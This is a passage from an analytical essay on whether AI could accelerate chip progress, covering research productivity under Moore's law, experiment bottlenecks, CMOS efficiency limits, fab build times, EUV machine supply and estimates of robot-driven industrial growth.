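### The growing effort behind Moore's law

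*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), the best-known study of research productivity, seems at first to contradict Forethought. It examined Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip of a given size, and found that each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity in semiconductors falls by about 6.8% a year, according to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), a press report on an early version of the study.

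Both findings can be true because they describe the same history in different units. An 18-fold increase in researchers is a little over four doublings. During that time chip density doubled about 25 times, by the count in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short commentary on the study. Dividing one by the other gives about six doublings of density for each doubling of researchers. If density doubled every two years, which is how What's New Under the Sun's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* states Moore's law, there were a few doublings fewer and the ratio is closer to five. That is about where Forethought starts. (Forethought counts cumulative research and Bloom and colleagues count researchers at work, but when both grow steadily for decades they grow at about the same rate.)

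An 18-fold increase over 25 doublings of density means that each doubling needed about 12% more researchers than the last. The industry had to hire those people, so its progress depended on a workforce that took around a decade to double. In an automated loop, doubling chip quality would let the same number of chips run twice as many AI researchers, while the next doubling would need only about 12% more. The loop can therefore accelerate even if ideas get steadily harder to find, as Bloom and colleagues say they do.

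However, the history is weaker evidence for an AI-run loop than it appears from the arithmetic. The industry was also spending more on machines, test wafers and factories during those decades, so researchers alone didn't produce the 25 doublings. Density is only a proxy for useful computation. The researchers also worked over more than forty years, so each group could build on the previous group's results.

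A huge number of AI researchers working at once would duplicate some of each other's work. Economists represent this with an exponent, usually written λ. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) explains that when λ is below 1, doubling parallel research effort less than doubles the rate of progress. If λ were 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers would speed up progress only tenfold. The feedback would remain, but fitting decades of chip research into a few years would be harder than the long-run returns imply.

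### Whether thinking can replace experiments

Circuit design depends less on physical experiments than any other part of chip research, because software can check much of it before the design goes to manufacturing. Process research relies heavily on experiments because an engineer testing a new way to etch or deposit a layer must run wafers through real machines, measure the result and try again. A method that works on its own may also cause defects many steps later. Lithography research needs prototypes of light sources, mirrors and other parts. AI can suggest better experiments and learn more from each one, but the number of wafers and tools still limits how many experiments a company can run.

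How much this matters depends on what economists call the elasticity of substitution, σ, between thinking and the other inputs. It measures how easily one can stand in for the other. A common formula for combined research effort F, with thinking L, equipment K and a weight γ on equipment, is:

F = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

F can grow without limit when σ is above 1, because enough thinking can make up for fixed equipment, but it has a ceiling when σ is below 1, however much thinking a company adds. When σ equals 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ), and Forethought's multiplication by 0.6 corresponds to this case.

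Nobody has a good estimate of σ for semiconductor research, but economists have tried to measure it for AI research, where the scarce equipment is the compute that runs experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. It measures how the labs' use of compute per employee changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. A strong shift towards the cheaper input indicates that the inputs can replace each other. The estimate was σ = 2.58, which would make thinking and compute good substitutes.

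Whitfill and Wu then tried a second version of the model, which counted experiments near the size of the leading AI models instead of raw compute. As leading AI models grow, a researcher needs more compute to test an idea at a realistic scale, so a given amount of compute allows fewer useful experiments. With this version, they estimated σ = −0.10. σ cannot be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments.

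The table shows what these elasticities would mean if thinking increased 100-fold, equipment stayed fixed and thinking had Forethought's 60% weight. The combination is only an illustration, because the elasticities come from AI research and the weight comes from an assumption about chips.

| Elasticity σ | Where the value comes from | Increase in research effort |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | Whitfill and Wu, raw compute | about 46-fold |
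| 1 | Implied by Forethought's calculation | about 16-fold |
| 0.5 | Chosen as an intermediate case | about 2.5-fold |
| 0 | Roughly Whitfill and Wu, near-frontier experiments | none |

The data don't show which of the two versions is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute at each lab, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first version is also doubtful, because adding the size of the training runs to the regression completely changes the answer, which shouldn't happen if that version were correct.

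Forecasters disagree about whether extra compute keeps helping AI research if the number of researchers doesn't keep pace. In a discussion under *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D*, one participant argued that AI researchers have vastly more compute than they had in 2012, at the time of the image-recognition network AlexNet, and that progress hasn't stalled for lack of people. Another replied that the scarce input is near-frontier experiments, whose number did not grow over that time. This participant added that if nobody had been allowed to run anything larger than AlexNet, extra compute might well have stopped helping, because there would have been too few people to plan so many experiments.

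Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, accept that improving algorithms often requires experiments that use a lot of compute, but find possible workarounds that could still allow a runaway feedback loop. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* holds the compute for experiments constant while AI labour grows. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* leaves experimental compute out of its model, but notes that it could be a strong complement to research labour and so a bottleneck.

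Simulation gives chip research a clear advantage over AI research. If AI built an accurate simulator of a manufacturing process, engineers could test thousands of recipes before using a wafer. A simulator of fixed quality gives only a one-off gain, though. In Whitfill and Wu's model, being able to learn from experiments a thousandth of the full size is equivalent to running a thousand times as many experiments, but it doesn't change whether progress explodes unless AI keeps getting better at extrapolating from small experiments to full-size ones.

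The disadvantage is that the loop doesn't directly produce the inputs it lacks. Better chips can ease a compute shortage in AI research, but they increase the supply of test wafers and lithography prototypes only indirectly, through better simulation or better tool designs. An AI-run chip industry could therefore have many more ideas than it can test, because it would still have to wait for the same machines.

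Forethought's 65% therefore looks somewhat high. Returns well above 1 are plausible for circuit and architecture work, where simulation is already good. Such returns for manufacturing processes and lithography machines depend on σ being at least about 1, and the only available estimates of σ come from a different field and conflict with each other.

### How much room is left

Even a strong loop stops at physical limits. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated these for CMOS, the technology in almost all digital chips. They measured efficiency in operations per joule of energy, and divided the energy of an operation into two parts:

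- **Switching transistors.** This part is the heat lost per switch times the number of switches per operation. They put the heat between 3 × 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁸ joules, and the number of switches between 30 and 3,000.
- **Charging wires.** This part depends on the wires' capacitance per metre, their length, how many of them an operation uses, and the square of the voltage. At the middle of the ranges it is several times larger than the energy for the transistors.

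Ho and colleagues drew values at random from these ranges many times and got a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule. Converted to 16-bit operations, that is about 200 times the efficiency of an Nvidia H100. The estimate is uncertain, and they summarise the possible improvement as 50- to 1,000-fold. The energy efficiency of graphics processors has doubled about every 2.7 years, and at that pace it would reach a 200-fold improvement in about 21 years.

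Forethought's larger figure, about six orders of magnitude (a factor of a million), assumes that engineers move beyond CMOS. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) starts from Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. At ordinary temperatures, one joule can erase at most 3 × 10²⁰ bits. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers erases roughly ten bits, so the limit is about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. Today's chips perform about 10¹³ operations per joule, which leaves room for an improvement of about three million times, or six and a half orders of magnitude.

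Real devices are unlikely to get that close. Ho and colleagues note that storing a bit reliably probably takes 10 to 100 times the Landauer minimum. This reduces Forethought's estimate of the room for improvement to about four and a half to five and a half orders of magnitude, without counting the energy used in wires.

Forethought points out that reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, could in principle beat Landauer's limit. Splitting Infinity's blog post *Semiconductors will see an end of history (eventually)* argues that it is unlikely to help much on Earth, because error correction is harder, the designs are more complicated and perfect reversibility is impossible. Making transistors smaller won't get the industry far past CMOS's limits either. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* predicts that shrinking will stop by the time key dimensions reach 0.7 nanometres.

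The limits also show that r can't stay near 4 for long. With r = 4, two doublings of cumulative research would make chips 256 times better, which is more than the central estimate of how far CMOS can improve. Forethought's r refers to computation per dollar and the limit to computation per joule, but computation per dollar can't keep rising indefinitely without gains in computation per joule, because chips need electricity. Ho and colleagues calculate that a $30,000 H100 uses about $3,000 of electricity over five years. Even if the chip were free, the cost of computing would fall only 11-fold unless the chip also used less energy.

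However, a 200-fold improvement leaves plenty of room to build a lead over the next few years. Experiments and delays are likely to slow the loop well before physical limits do.

### From a better design to installed chips

A new chip design for an existing manufacturing process has the shortest delay. Forethought says a fab can start printing the design within weeks, but would need about a year to print as many chips as already exist, if the stock of chips doubles as fast as Nvidia's AI revenue has. A developer could get enough chips for one large training run sooner by reserving more of the output for that run. Production has been slower in practice so far, as OpenAI's Jalapeño chip is due to reach large volumes about two years after tape-out.

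A new process takes longer because engineers have to bring it into a working fab, adjust the equipment and raise the yield, and designers have to redo their layouts. A better lithography machine takes even longer because ASML has to build it before a fab can install it and develop a process that uses it.

Forethought doesn't expect the slowest of these steps to limit the speed of the whole loop, because AI would speed up the quick steps first and the resulting progress would help shorten the others. It also thinks the slowest work, basic materials science, contributes relatively little. But it counts ASML's research among the larger sources of progress, and improvements from that research have to wait for new machines. For the first few years, then, most of the gain would have to come from better chip designs made with processes that fabs already run.

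Those designs enter a stock made up mostly of older chips. Suppose a country's fabs produce the same number of wafers each year, and the chips from the past three years are all still in use, with each year's chips providing one unit of compute. In the fourth year, a new design gets 50% more computation from each wafer. Total compute is then 3 + 1.5 = 4.5 units, which is 12.5% more than the 4 units the country would have had without the improvement.

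New chips make up more of the stock when output is growing. If output doubles every year, the four years contribute 1, 2, 4 and 8 units, or 15 in total. With the better design the last year contributes 12 instead of 8, and the total is 19, which is about 27% more. The general rule is:

increase in total compute = share of new chips in the stock × (improvement − 1)

The share is measured in compute before the improvement. If the compute added each year were 2.5 times the previous year's, the recent rate for AI chips worldwide, the increase would be 31%, equal to between three and four months of growth at that rate.

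The figure of 1.5 is an assumption. The published gains for Jalapeño are per watt, and a chip that does 1.5 times the work per watt may do more or less than 1.5 times the work per wafer. Work per watt is the better measure where electricity is scarce. An operator short of electricity could also avoid some of the dilution by replacing old chips with new ones in the same data centre, but chips have been scarce in 2026, which gives operators good reason to keep the old ones running.

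A realistic gain from AI alone may also be much smaller than 1.5. If AI made a whole chip 10% smaller, more than OpenAI's published area savings can achieve, a wafer would hold about 11% more chips. By the same calculation, total compute would then rise by about 3% with equal yearly output, and 6% if output doubles.

Memory could reduce the benefit further. According to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), the 16-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips has doubled every 1.43 years, while their memory size and bandwidth have doubled only about every 3.3 to 3.4 years. Faster arithmetic does little for a chip that is waiting for data, and a better logic design doesn't increase the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

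Repeated improvements would have a much larger effect than a single one. Suppose output doubles every year and AI improves chips by a factor of 1.5 each year beyond the gains that would have come anyway. After three such years, total compute would be 163 units instead of 63, or about 2.6 times as much. But Nvidia's chips already get about 1.6 times faster every year at 16-bit arithmetic. An extra factor of 1.5 would mean making them almost 2.5 times faster each year, which is nearly twice the usual number of doublings per year. Some of Nvidia's past gain also came from putting more silicon in each package, which doesn't increase computation per wafer. Premise 2 therefore holds only if AI speeds up chip progress every year, including the parts that depend on experiments, and no AI-designed chip has yet provided evidence of that.

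## How long fabs and their machines take to build

Better designs get more compute out of each wafer, but to make more wafers, a country needs new fabs or higher output from existing ones. Premise 3 is that AI and robots can speed up the construction of fabs and the machines inside them. Whether this is true depends on what takes up the time today.

A fab that takes three years to build produces no chips during that time, but companies can build many fabs at once. A shortage of lithography machines would limit how many of those fabs can operate, however quickly builders finish them.

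### From permit to full output

A company first needs a site and permits. The ground has to be stable because the machines are very sensitive to vibration. VerWey (2021), in *No Permits, No Fabs*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, estimates that a modern fab uses around five million gallons of water a day, and that a leading-edge one can use as much electricity as 50,000 homes. Many of the chemicals and gases used in a fab need their own permits. In the United States, permits for a larger fab can take 12 to 18 months, according to a 2017 report by the president's science advisers, cited in CSIS's *Streamlining the Permitting Process for Fab Construction*.

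Builders then put up the shell and, inside it, the dust-free clean room. The shell accounts for 20 to 40% of the cost of a new fab, and most of the rest goes on machines. Toolmakers deliver the machines in pieces. One EUV machine fills 40 freight containers, which travel on 20 trucks and three cargo planes. Technicians reassemble each machine and connect it to power, water and gases. Engineers then carry out qualification, running test wafers until every machine, and then the whole process, meets its specification. Production can start after qualification, but yield is usually low at first and climbs as engineers trace the causes of defects.

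VerWey measured the time from the start of construction to the start of production for 635 fabs built on new sites between 1990 and 2020. The average was 682 days, or just under two years. This excludes the time needed to get permits beforehand and to reach normal yield afterward. Japan was the fastest, averaging 584 days, and South Korea averaged 620.

| Country | Average days, 1990–2020 | Average days, 2010–2020 | New fabs, 2010–2020 |
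|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 654 | 642 | 27 |
| China | 701 | 675 | 95 |
| United States | 736 (all the Americas) | 918 | 22 |

In the 1990s an American fab took an average of 665 days to build, and that average had since risen by 38%. The growing size and complexity of fabs can't be the main reason, because Taiwan's average rose by only about 5% over the same period. Foreign companies such as Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC owned most of the large advanced fabs in China, so the speed of construction there doesn't show that China's own chipmakers were skilled builders.

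Exyte, an engineering company that builds fabs, also found a large gap: including permits and design, a fab takes about 19 months in Taiwan and 38 in the United States, according to Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much*. Exyte blames slow permits and American crews not building around the clock. McKinsey's *Semiconductor fabs* adds that few American builders have experience with large fabs. AI could prepare a permit application in a day, but laws and agencies determine how long the review takes. The United States could therefore save many months without new technology, and might fail to save them even with very good AI.

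### Arizona and the newest fabs

TSMC announced its site in Phoenix, Arizona, in 2020, and the first fab there entered volume production in late 2024, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase* (2026). The first chipmaking equipment arrived in 2022, about two years before volume production began. In July 2026, Chen described the fab as profitable but still increasing its output (*TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, 2026).

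The second fab is going faster. Chen reported that TSMC would start moving machines into it in the fourth quarter of 2026, and The Korea Times' *Trump to break ground on TSMC's Arizona expansion in US chipmaking push* (2026) puts mass production in the third quarter of 2027, less than a year later. TSMC had originally planned to start production in 2028. Its chairman, C.C. Wei, attributed the earlier date to pressure from American customers, according to Focus Taiwan.

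Construction of the third fab had begun by January 2026, and the first machines are due in September 2027, so the shell and clean room will take at least 20 months. If installation and qualification go as quickly as TSMC plans for the second fab, production could start in the summer of 2028, about two and a half years after construction began. TSMC was preparing the site for the fourth fab in July 2026 and broke ground on the fifth phase on 4 December.

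TSMC has raised its planned American investment from $165 billion to $265 billion, which is to pay for ten fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre. TrendForce lists new 3-nanometre fabs due to start production in Tainan, Taiwan, in the first half of 2027 and in Japan in 2028. Because fabs take this long to build, nearly all the advanced wafers that AI companies can buy before the end of 2028 will come from fabs that already exist or are under construction.

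### Why EUV machines are hard to multiply

Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, described in a March 2026 interview why ASML, the only seller of EUV machines, can't quickly build many more. He divides the machine into four main parts:

- **The light source**, which ASML's subsidiary Cymer makes in San Diego. It releases tiny droplets of tin and hits each one with three laser pulses. The first two spread the droplet into the right shape, and the third makes it give off light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres.
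- **The optics**, which come mainly from the German company Zeiss. Each machine has about 18 mirrors coated with many extremely thin layers. A flaw in a layer or a slight error in the curvature spoils the image.
- **The reticle stage**, which is made in Connecticut and holds the mask.
- **The wafer stage**, which is made in Europe. It moves the wafer in the opposite direction to the mask, and both accelerate at about nine times the force of gravity.

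The machine has to align each layer with the previous one to within about three nanometres, so every moving part has to be more precise than that. Patel calls mirror production artisanal. Zeiss makes hundreds or low thousands of the mirrors a year, and he guesses that fewer than a thousand of its employees work on them. A lens for an ASML machine takes more than 12 months to make, according to an older report on TechPowerUp. ASML assembles and tests the machine in the Netherlands, takes it apart, ships it to the customer, then reassembles and tests it again, which takes many months. The whole chain has over ten thousand suppliers, according to Patel.

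ASML is nevertheless expanding. It shipped 44 standard EUV machines in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). In its July results, ASML (2026) put its 2026 capacity at about 65 machines. It planned to add 30% for 2027 and was looking into adding another 30% for 2028, which would mean about 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028. By October, it expected demand to exceed even this and was looking for ways to add more than 30% for 2028, according to dpa-AFX's *ASML Q3 Profit Surges, Lifts FY26 Outlook* (2026). Some customers have asked about orders for 2029 and 2030, but ASML doesn't plan to update its longer-term outlook until June 2027. Before these announcements, Patel expected slightly more than 100 machines a year by the end of the decade.

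ASML doesn't need a new clean room for its planned increases, according to Statementdog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a Chinese transcript of the July investor call. It can therefore raise output somewhat by organising its existing plants better, and AI might help with this. Further growth would also depend on how fast Zeiss, Cymer and their own suppliers can expand.

Inventing a better machine takes longer than making more of an existing one. ASML had EUV working to some extent in the early 2010s, but it reached mass production only around 2020. ASML's newest type, High-NA EUV, prints finer patterns. By October 2025, customers had run more than 300,000 wafers on these machines (ASML 2025), and a year later Intel alone had exposed over a million. Even so, Intel and Samsung don't plan to use them in production until 2028, and TSMC not until 2030 or 2031. If AI designed a better lithography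 machine, chipmakers would still have to test it like this, although they might finish faster.

### How many gigawatts the machines allow

AI companies often measure their plans in gigawatts, the power that a data centre full of chips draws. Patel used this unit to work out how many EUV machines the industry needs. A gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips takes about 55,000 wafers made on a 3-nanometre process, 6,000 on a 5-nanometre process, and 170,000 wafers of DRAM (ordinary working memory and the dies that go into HBM). Each 3-nanometre wafer goes through an EUV machine about 20 times, once for each of its finest layers, so the 55,000 wafers need about 1.1 million passes. The other wafers bring the total to roughly 2 million.

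Patel assumes that a machine handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time:

machines per gigawatt = 2,000,000 ÷ (75 × 0.9 × 8,760 hours) ≈ 3.4

He rounds this to three and a half. Chipmakers now have 250 to 300 EUV machines, and he expects them to have about 700 by the end of 2030. If all of those machines were used only for AI chips, they could support about 200 gigawatts of new chips a year. Sam Altman of OpenAI has spoken of adding a gigawatt a week by then, which would take about a quarter of that capacity.

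The estimate doesn't change much under ASML's newer plans, because most of the machines running in 2030 will have arrived earlier. The table starts from Patel's 250 to 300 existing machines and adds ASML's figures for 2026 to 2028.

| ASML's output after 2028 | EUV machines at the end of 2030 | Most AI chips per year |
|---|---|---|
| Patel's own forecast | about 700 | 200 GW |
| Stays at 110 a year | 730–780 | 210–220 GW |
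| Keeps growing by 30% a year | 840–890 | 240–255 GW |

All three figures include machines that arrive late in 2030, which would barely have started operating. Excluding all 2030 deliveries lowers the middle case to 180 or 190 gigawatts.

The assumed speed matters much more. ASML's current model is rated at 230 wafers an hour, three times Patel's figure. At that speed a gigawatt would need only 1.1 machines, and 700 machines could support over 600 gigawatts a year. Real fabs won't reach this, since many of their machines are older and slower, and layers that need more light take longer to expose. But Patel says he left speed improvements out of his calculation for simplicity, so 200 gigawatts is probably too low as a physical ceiling.

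In the middle case, the number of EUV machines rises about 2.7-fold in five years, or 22% a year. More machines alone therefore can't sustain the recent 2.5-fold yearly growth in the computing power of AI chips sold. The rest has to come from faster machines, better chips, or wafers that would otherwise go into phones and PCs. Patel thinks there are few wafers left to take from those products. Epoch AI found that the large American designers accounted for 11% of leading-edge logic wafers through 2025, which suggests that more could be taken.

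The scarcity of EUV machines limits the number of wafers, but better designs can get more compute from each wafer. While the machines are scarce, the chip technology loop therefore helps the leader more than faster fab construction does.

Chipmakers could also avoid EUV by using old 7-nanometre fabs, which can print with an earlier technology called deep ultraviolet (DUV). Patel's interviewer suggested this, pointing out that Nvidia's B100 does only about three times as much 16-bit arithmetic per second as the 7-nanometre A100, and that some of this gain came from better design. Patel replied that arithmetic speed understates the difference. Large models run on many chips at once, and data moves at tens of terabytes a second inside a chip, about one terabyte a second between neighbouring chips, and about a tenth of that between racks. Each chip made on an older process has less computing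 power, so more of the data has to move between chips and racks, which is slower.

To show how much this matters, Patel compared two generations of Nvidia chips, Hopper and Blackwell. When they serve some models at 100 tokens a second, Blackwell performs about 20 times better, far more than its arithmetic speed would suggest. But he also says Nvidia makes both on the same process, so this gap comes from design and networking. He accepts that some of those improvements would carry over to 7-nanometre chips. He also thinks AI companies might turn to old fabs if compute became valuable enough to justify the extra cost and electricity, in which case the EUV limit would make extra compute more expensive but still possible.

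### Memory, packaging and electricity

Memory production may limit the supply of AI chips for longer than logic production does. By Patel's figures, a gigawatt of Rubin chips needs almost three times as many memory wafers as logic wafers. CNAS explains that a gigabyte of HBM takes three to four times as many wafers as a gigabyte of standard DRAM, and that each generation of AI chips uses more HBM. Memory makers used to increase output by fitting more bits on each wafer, but density has hardly improved in the past decade, so they now need new fabs.

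Memory makers have good reasons to be cautious about expanding. More than 20 significant producers competed in the 1990s, and repeated cycles of shortage and overbuilding have left three main ones. These three were losing money in 2023 and 2024 and cut their investment, which partly caused today's shortage. Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, expects supply to remain well below demand "for the foreseeable future", and SK Hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, has said that the shortage could last until 2030. ASML's sales to memory makers should rise by about 75% in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, but it will take time for the new machines to start producing chips.

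For logic chips, Wei said in April 2026 that supply would not meet demand until 2027. TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* (2026), a newsletter article, expected three more years of tight supply. By October, ASML reported that its largest customers expected shortages through at least 2028. Producers benefit when customers worry about shortages and order early, so these statements deserve some skepticism. TSMC's spending plans support its statement, though. S&P Global (2026) reports that TSMC plans to invest $60 to $64 billion in 2026, when analysts had expected $53.6 billion.

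Advanced packaging is easier to expand. It was the tightest limit on AI chip production in 2023, but TSMC has since added a lot of CoWoS packaging capacity, and SemiAnalysis now describes the supply as "tight but easing". Shortages still affect some companies. Analysts cut their forecast of Google's 2026 chip output from four million to three million, reportedly because Google couldn't get enough packaging.

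Power supplies and data centres can also be built faster than fabs. Patel says a data centre takes less than a year to build and that Amazon has finished some in eight months. Developers who can't get a grid connection can install gas turbines on site. But these methods have worked for additions of a few gigawatts at a time. The United States struggled to raise growth in its power supply from zero to about 2% a year, so electricity could easily become the tightest limit again if chip output approached 200 gigawatts a year.

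### More chips from existing fabs

AI can raise output without a new building if it helps a fab to waste fewer wafers or use its machines better. Chipmakers and toolmakers apply machine learning to several tasks of this kind:

- **Mask computation.** The finest patterns blur when light projects them onto a wafer, so software works out distorted mask shapes that will print correctly. An exact simulation takes a huge amount of computing, and neural networks can approximate parts of it much faster.
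- **Process control.** Models use sensor readings to estimate how a step went without measuring every wafer, then adjust the settings for the next one.
- **Yield analysis.** Image recognition sorts defects by type, which helps engineers find the machine or step that caused them.
- **Scheduling.** A wafer returns to the same kinds of machine many times, and a program decides which batch goes next.

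The toolmaker ASML bought about 11% of the French AI company Mistral in 2025 and took a seat on its strategic committee. ASML intends to build AI into all its products to improve their performance and productivity, according to TipRanks' *ASML reports Q3 EPS EUR 5.49 vs. EUR 5.28 last year*. No measured gains support this plan yet.

AI could add only a limited number of good chips by improving yield, because yield can't exceed 100%. If 60% of the chips on a wafer work and better process control raises this to 75%, the fab gets 25% more good chips from the same wafers. Perfect yield would give it 67% more. A fab that already has a yield of 90% can gain 11% at most. The gain is therefore largest for new processes and new fabs. Suppose a new fab's yield would normally climb steadily from 40% to 80% over its first year, and AI halves the time this takes. Average yield over the year is then 70%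 instead of 60%, so the fab produces about 17% more good chips that year, but no more than it otherwise would have in later years.

Better scheduling can add little output by keeping machines busier, because they are already busy. TSMC used 96.6% of its capacity in the second quarter of 2026, so using the rest would add only 3.5% to output. CNAS reports that TSMC has even run some production lines above planned capacity, partly by delaying maintenance.

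ASML's next EUV model, due in early 2027, will process 260 wafers an hour instead of 230, so each machine can make 21,600 more exposures a month in the same clean room. ASML also sells upgrades that speed up machines already in use, and these arrive much sooner than a new fab could be built. TSMC is converting 5-nanometre machines to 3-nanometre production. Over the next two or three years, AI could probably raise chip output more by helping with changes like these than by speeding up construction. But each change would add perhaps 10 to 25% to output, and most can be made only once.

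### How much of the delay AI could remove

Suppose a fab takes 36 months from permit to production, and AI can't shorten half of that time but makes the rest of the work ten times faster. The project then takes 18 + 18/10 months, or about 20. As with chip verification, the result depends mostly on the share of the time that AI can't shorten. If that share is a quarter, the fab takes about 12 months, and if it is three-quarters, about 28.

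This calculation assumes that the stages follow one another, but some of them overlap. Chipmakers order machines long before the building is ready, so a better approximation is:

time to production = the longer of (permits and building, wait for machines) + installation and qualification

If a fab's building takes 20 months to construct, its machines arrive after 20 months, and installation and qualification take another 10, production starts after 30 months. Using AI and robots to cut construction to 5 months would not change that date if the machines still took 20 months to arrive. Faster construction helps only if ASML and the other toolmakers speed up too, and at the end of 2026 ASML is already taking orders for 2028.

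Some of the waiting is hard to avoid because physical processes take time. Zeiss has to build up the layers of its mirrors and check them. Each trial of a complete manufacturing process takes weeks or months, because a wafer has to pass through every step before engineers can test the finished chips. Construction mistakes are easier to avoid. Exyte's *Challenges and opportunities in semiconductor fab planning and construction* proposes testing a digital model of the whole plant before construction, so that engineers find mistakes while they are still cheap to fix.

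Forethought replies that such delays may shrink, because companies in a hurry would use their AI to develop quicker ways to build chip factories. In one of its scenarios, the delays at first keep growth no faster than AI progress was between 2020 and 2024. Growth then accelerates until compute, adjusted for better software, doubles within months or less.

Some good evidence supports this reply. TSMC expects to go from installing machines to production in less than a year at its second Arizona fab, compared with about two years at the first. ASML is raising its output by almost half in a single year. Packaging went from the tightest limit to a minor one in about three years. Companies did this mostly with money and experience, and much of the industry hasn't yet tried hard to speed up. TSMC and the large memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, despite the AI boom. Patel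 says that ASML and Zeiss have not attempted a massive expansion because they don't believe the demand forecasts. They could certainly charge enough to pay for one. By his estimate, a gigawatt of data-centre capacity costs about $50 billion, and the EUV machines needed to make its chips cost $1.2 billion.

Fabs in Taiwan took slightly longer to build in the 2010s than in the 1990s, even though software and construction equipment had improved. Engineers may have used these improvements to build more complicated fabs in the same time, in which case the average build time understates the progress. But an AI-driven industry would also want increasingly complicated fabs, and could use its improvements to build those rather than to build faster.

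Most of the examples of faster progress also come from catching up with good practice or using spare room, which can't continue indefinitely. An American fab built as fast as a Taiwanese one would still take 21 months from the start of construction, by VerWey's figures for the 2010s. To get well below that, AI would have to speed up the slowest suppliers, where a few hundred specialists do much of the work by skill and experience. Patel thinks nobody can train replacements for them quickly. An AI that learned their skills could remove one of the worst shortages in the industry, but the specialists have written down little of what they know, and much of the work is manual.

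## How fast robots could multiply factories

Robots that could do the manual work in fabs and at their suppliers could also build more factories and more robots. Once machines can do all the work of making machines, a shortage of workers would no longer limit production, and growth could accelerate. Researchers call this an industrial explosion, and the second half of premise 3 depends on it. The best estimates suggest that a fully automated economy could double its output every one to three years. These estimates cover the whole economy, and chip production would probably lag behind it for at least the first several years.

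### Three stages of automation

In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to begin by directing human workers. Workers could carry phones with cameras and microphones, which AI could use to watch what they do, advise each of them and coordinate large projects. This requires no new robots, so it could come first.

Davidson and Hadshar estimate that AI could raise physical output about tenfold by directing human workers. Workers would become about twice as productive, because the best workers in a firm already produce 1.5 to 2 times the average. Better organisation would triple output, because top firms are about three times as productive as the average one. The manual workforce would also double, as people who lose office jobs to AI move into physical work. Multiplied together, these gains come to 12, which Davidson and Hadshar round to 10.

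The first two gains probably overlap, since good firms owe part of their advantage to good workers. Extra workers also need machines to work with. TSMC already uses almost all of its capacity, so better advice to its technicians can't make its fabs produce ten times as many chips. In chipmaking, this stage would help construction crews more than the fabs.

In the second stage, robots replace the human workers. Many factories, each making parts for the others' machines, could together reproduce the whole network, so no single robot would have to be able to copy itself. Growth would accelerate as robots became cheaper to make. Based on how costs have fallen in other industries, Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double one to five times before the growth rate itself doubles.

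The last stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build things from the bottom up. Small organisms reproduce faster than large ones. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar therefore suggest days or weeks as the fastest possible doubling time for machines. Fruit flies show that fast self-copying is physically possible, but they eat food that already exists, while machines would have to mine and refine their materials. Nobody has built such machines, so the second stage is the one to test.

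### How long a robot population takes to double

The most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years. Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate how fast the stock could double if AI controlled the robots but physical technology stayed the same.

In their first method, Davidson and Hadshar compare what factories produce in a year with what the factories are worth. American manufacturers produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment (Forethought prints billions, but must mean trillions). At that rate, factories would need about two years to produce value equal to their own. Davidson and Hadshar think skilled AI control could make this two to four times faster, cutting the time to a year or less. They ignore the cost of human labour, roughly half of the total, because they expect the gain from running day and night to outweigh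 it.

The second method starts from wages. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night, and is twice as productive as the average worker, would do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it costs $100,000 to make, it pays for itself in five months. But the price of a robot includes only a small share of the cost of the factory that made it, because the owner expects to use the factory for perhaps ten years. If the robot population doubles every year, most of the factories have to be new, and their cost is spread over far fewer robots. Rushed construction also costs more. These corrections raise the estimate to one or two years, and removing the cost of human office work lowers it to about one year.

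Davidson and Hadshar's appendix nevertheless ends with a doubling time of "a few years". Over six years, a robot population that doubles every year grows 64-fold, while one that doubles every three years grows fourfold.

Other estimates of the payback time range from six weeks to six months. They show how much companies would want robots, not how fast factories could build them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that a robot could earn 200% a year and pay for itself in less than six months. Such returns would attract outside investors, so at first only the speed of building robots would limit their number.

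### Binder's input-output calculation

A more thorough way to find that speed is to look at the whole economy that makes the robots. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) does this with official statistics on what American industries buy from each other. Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, gives the technical details in a series of posts, *The AI Industrial Explosion*.

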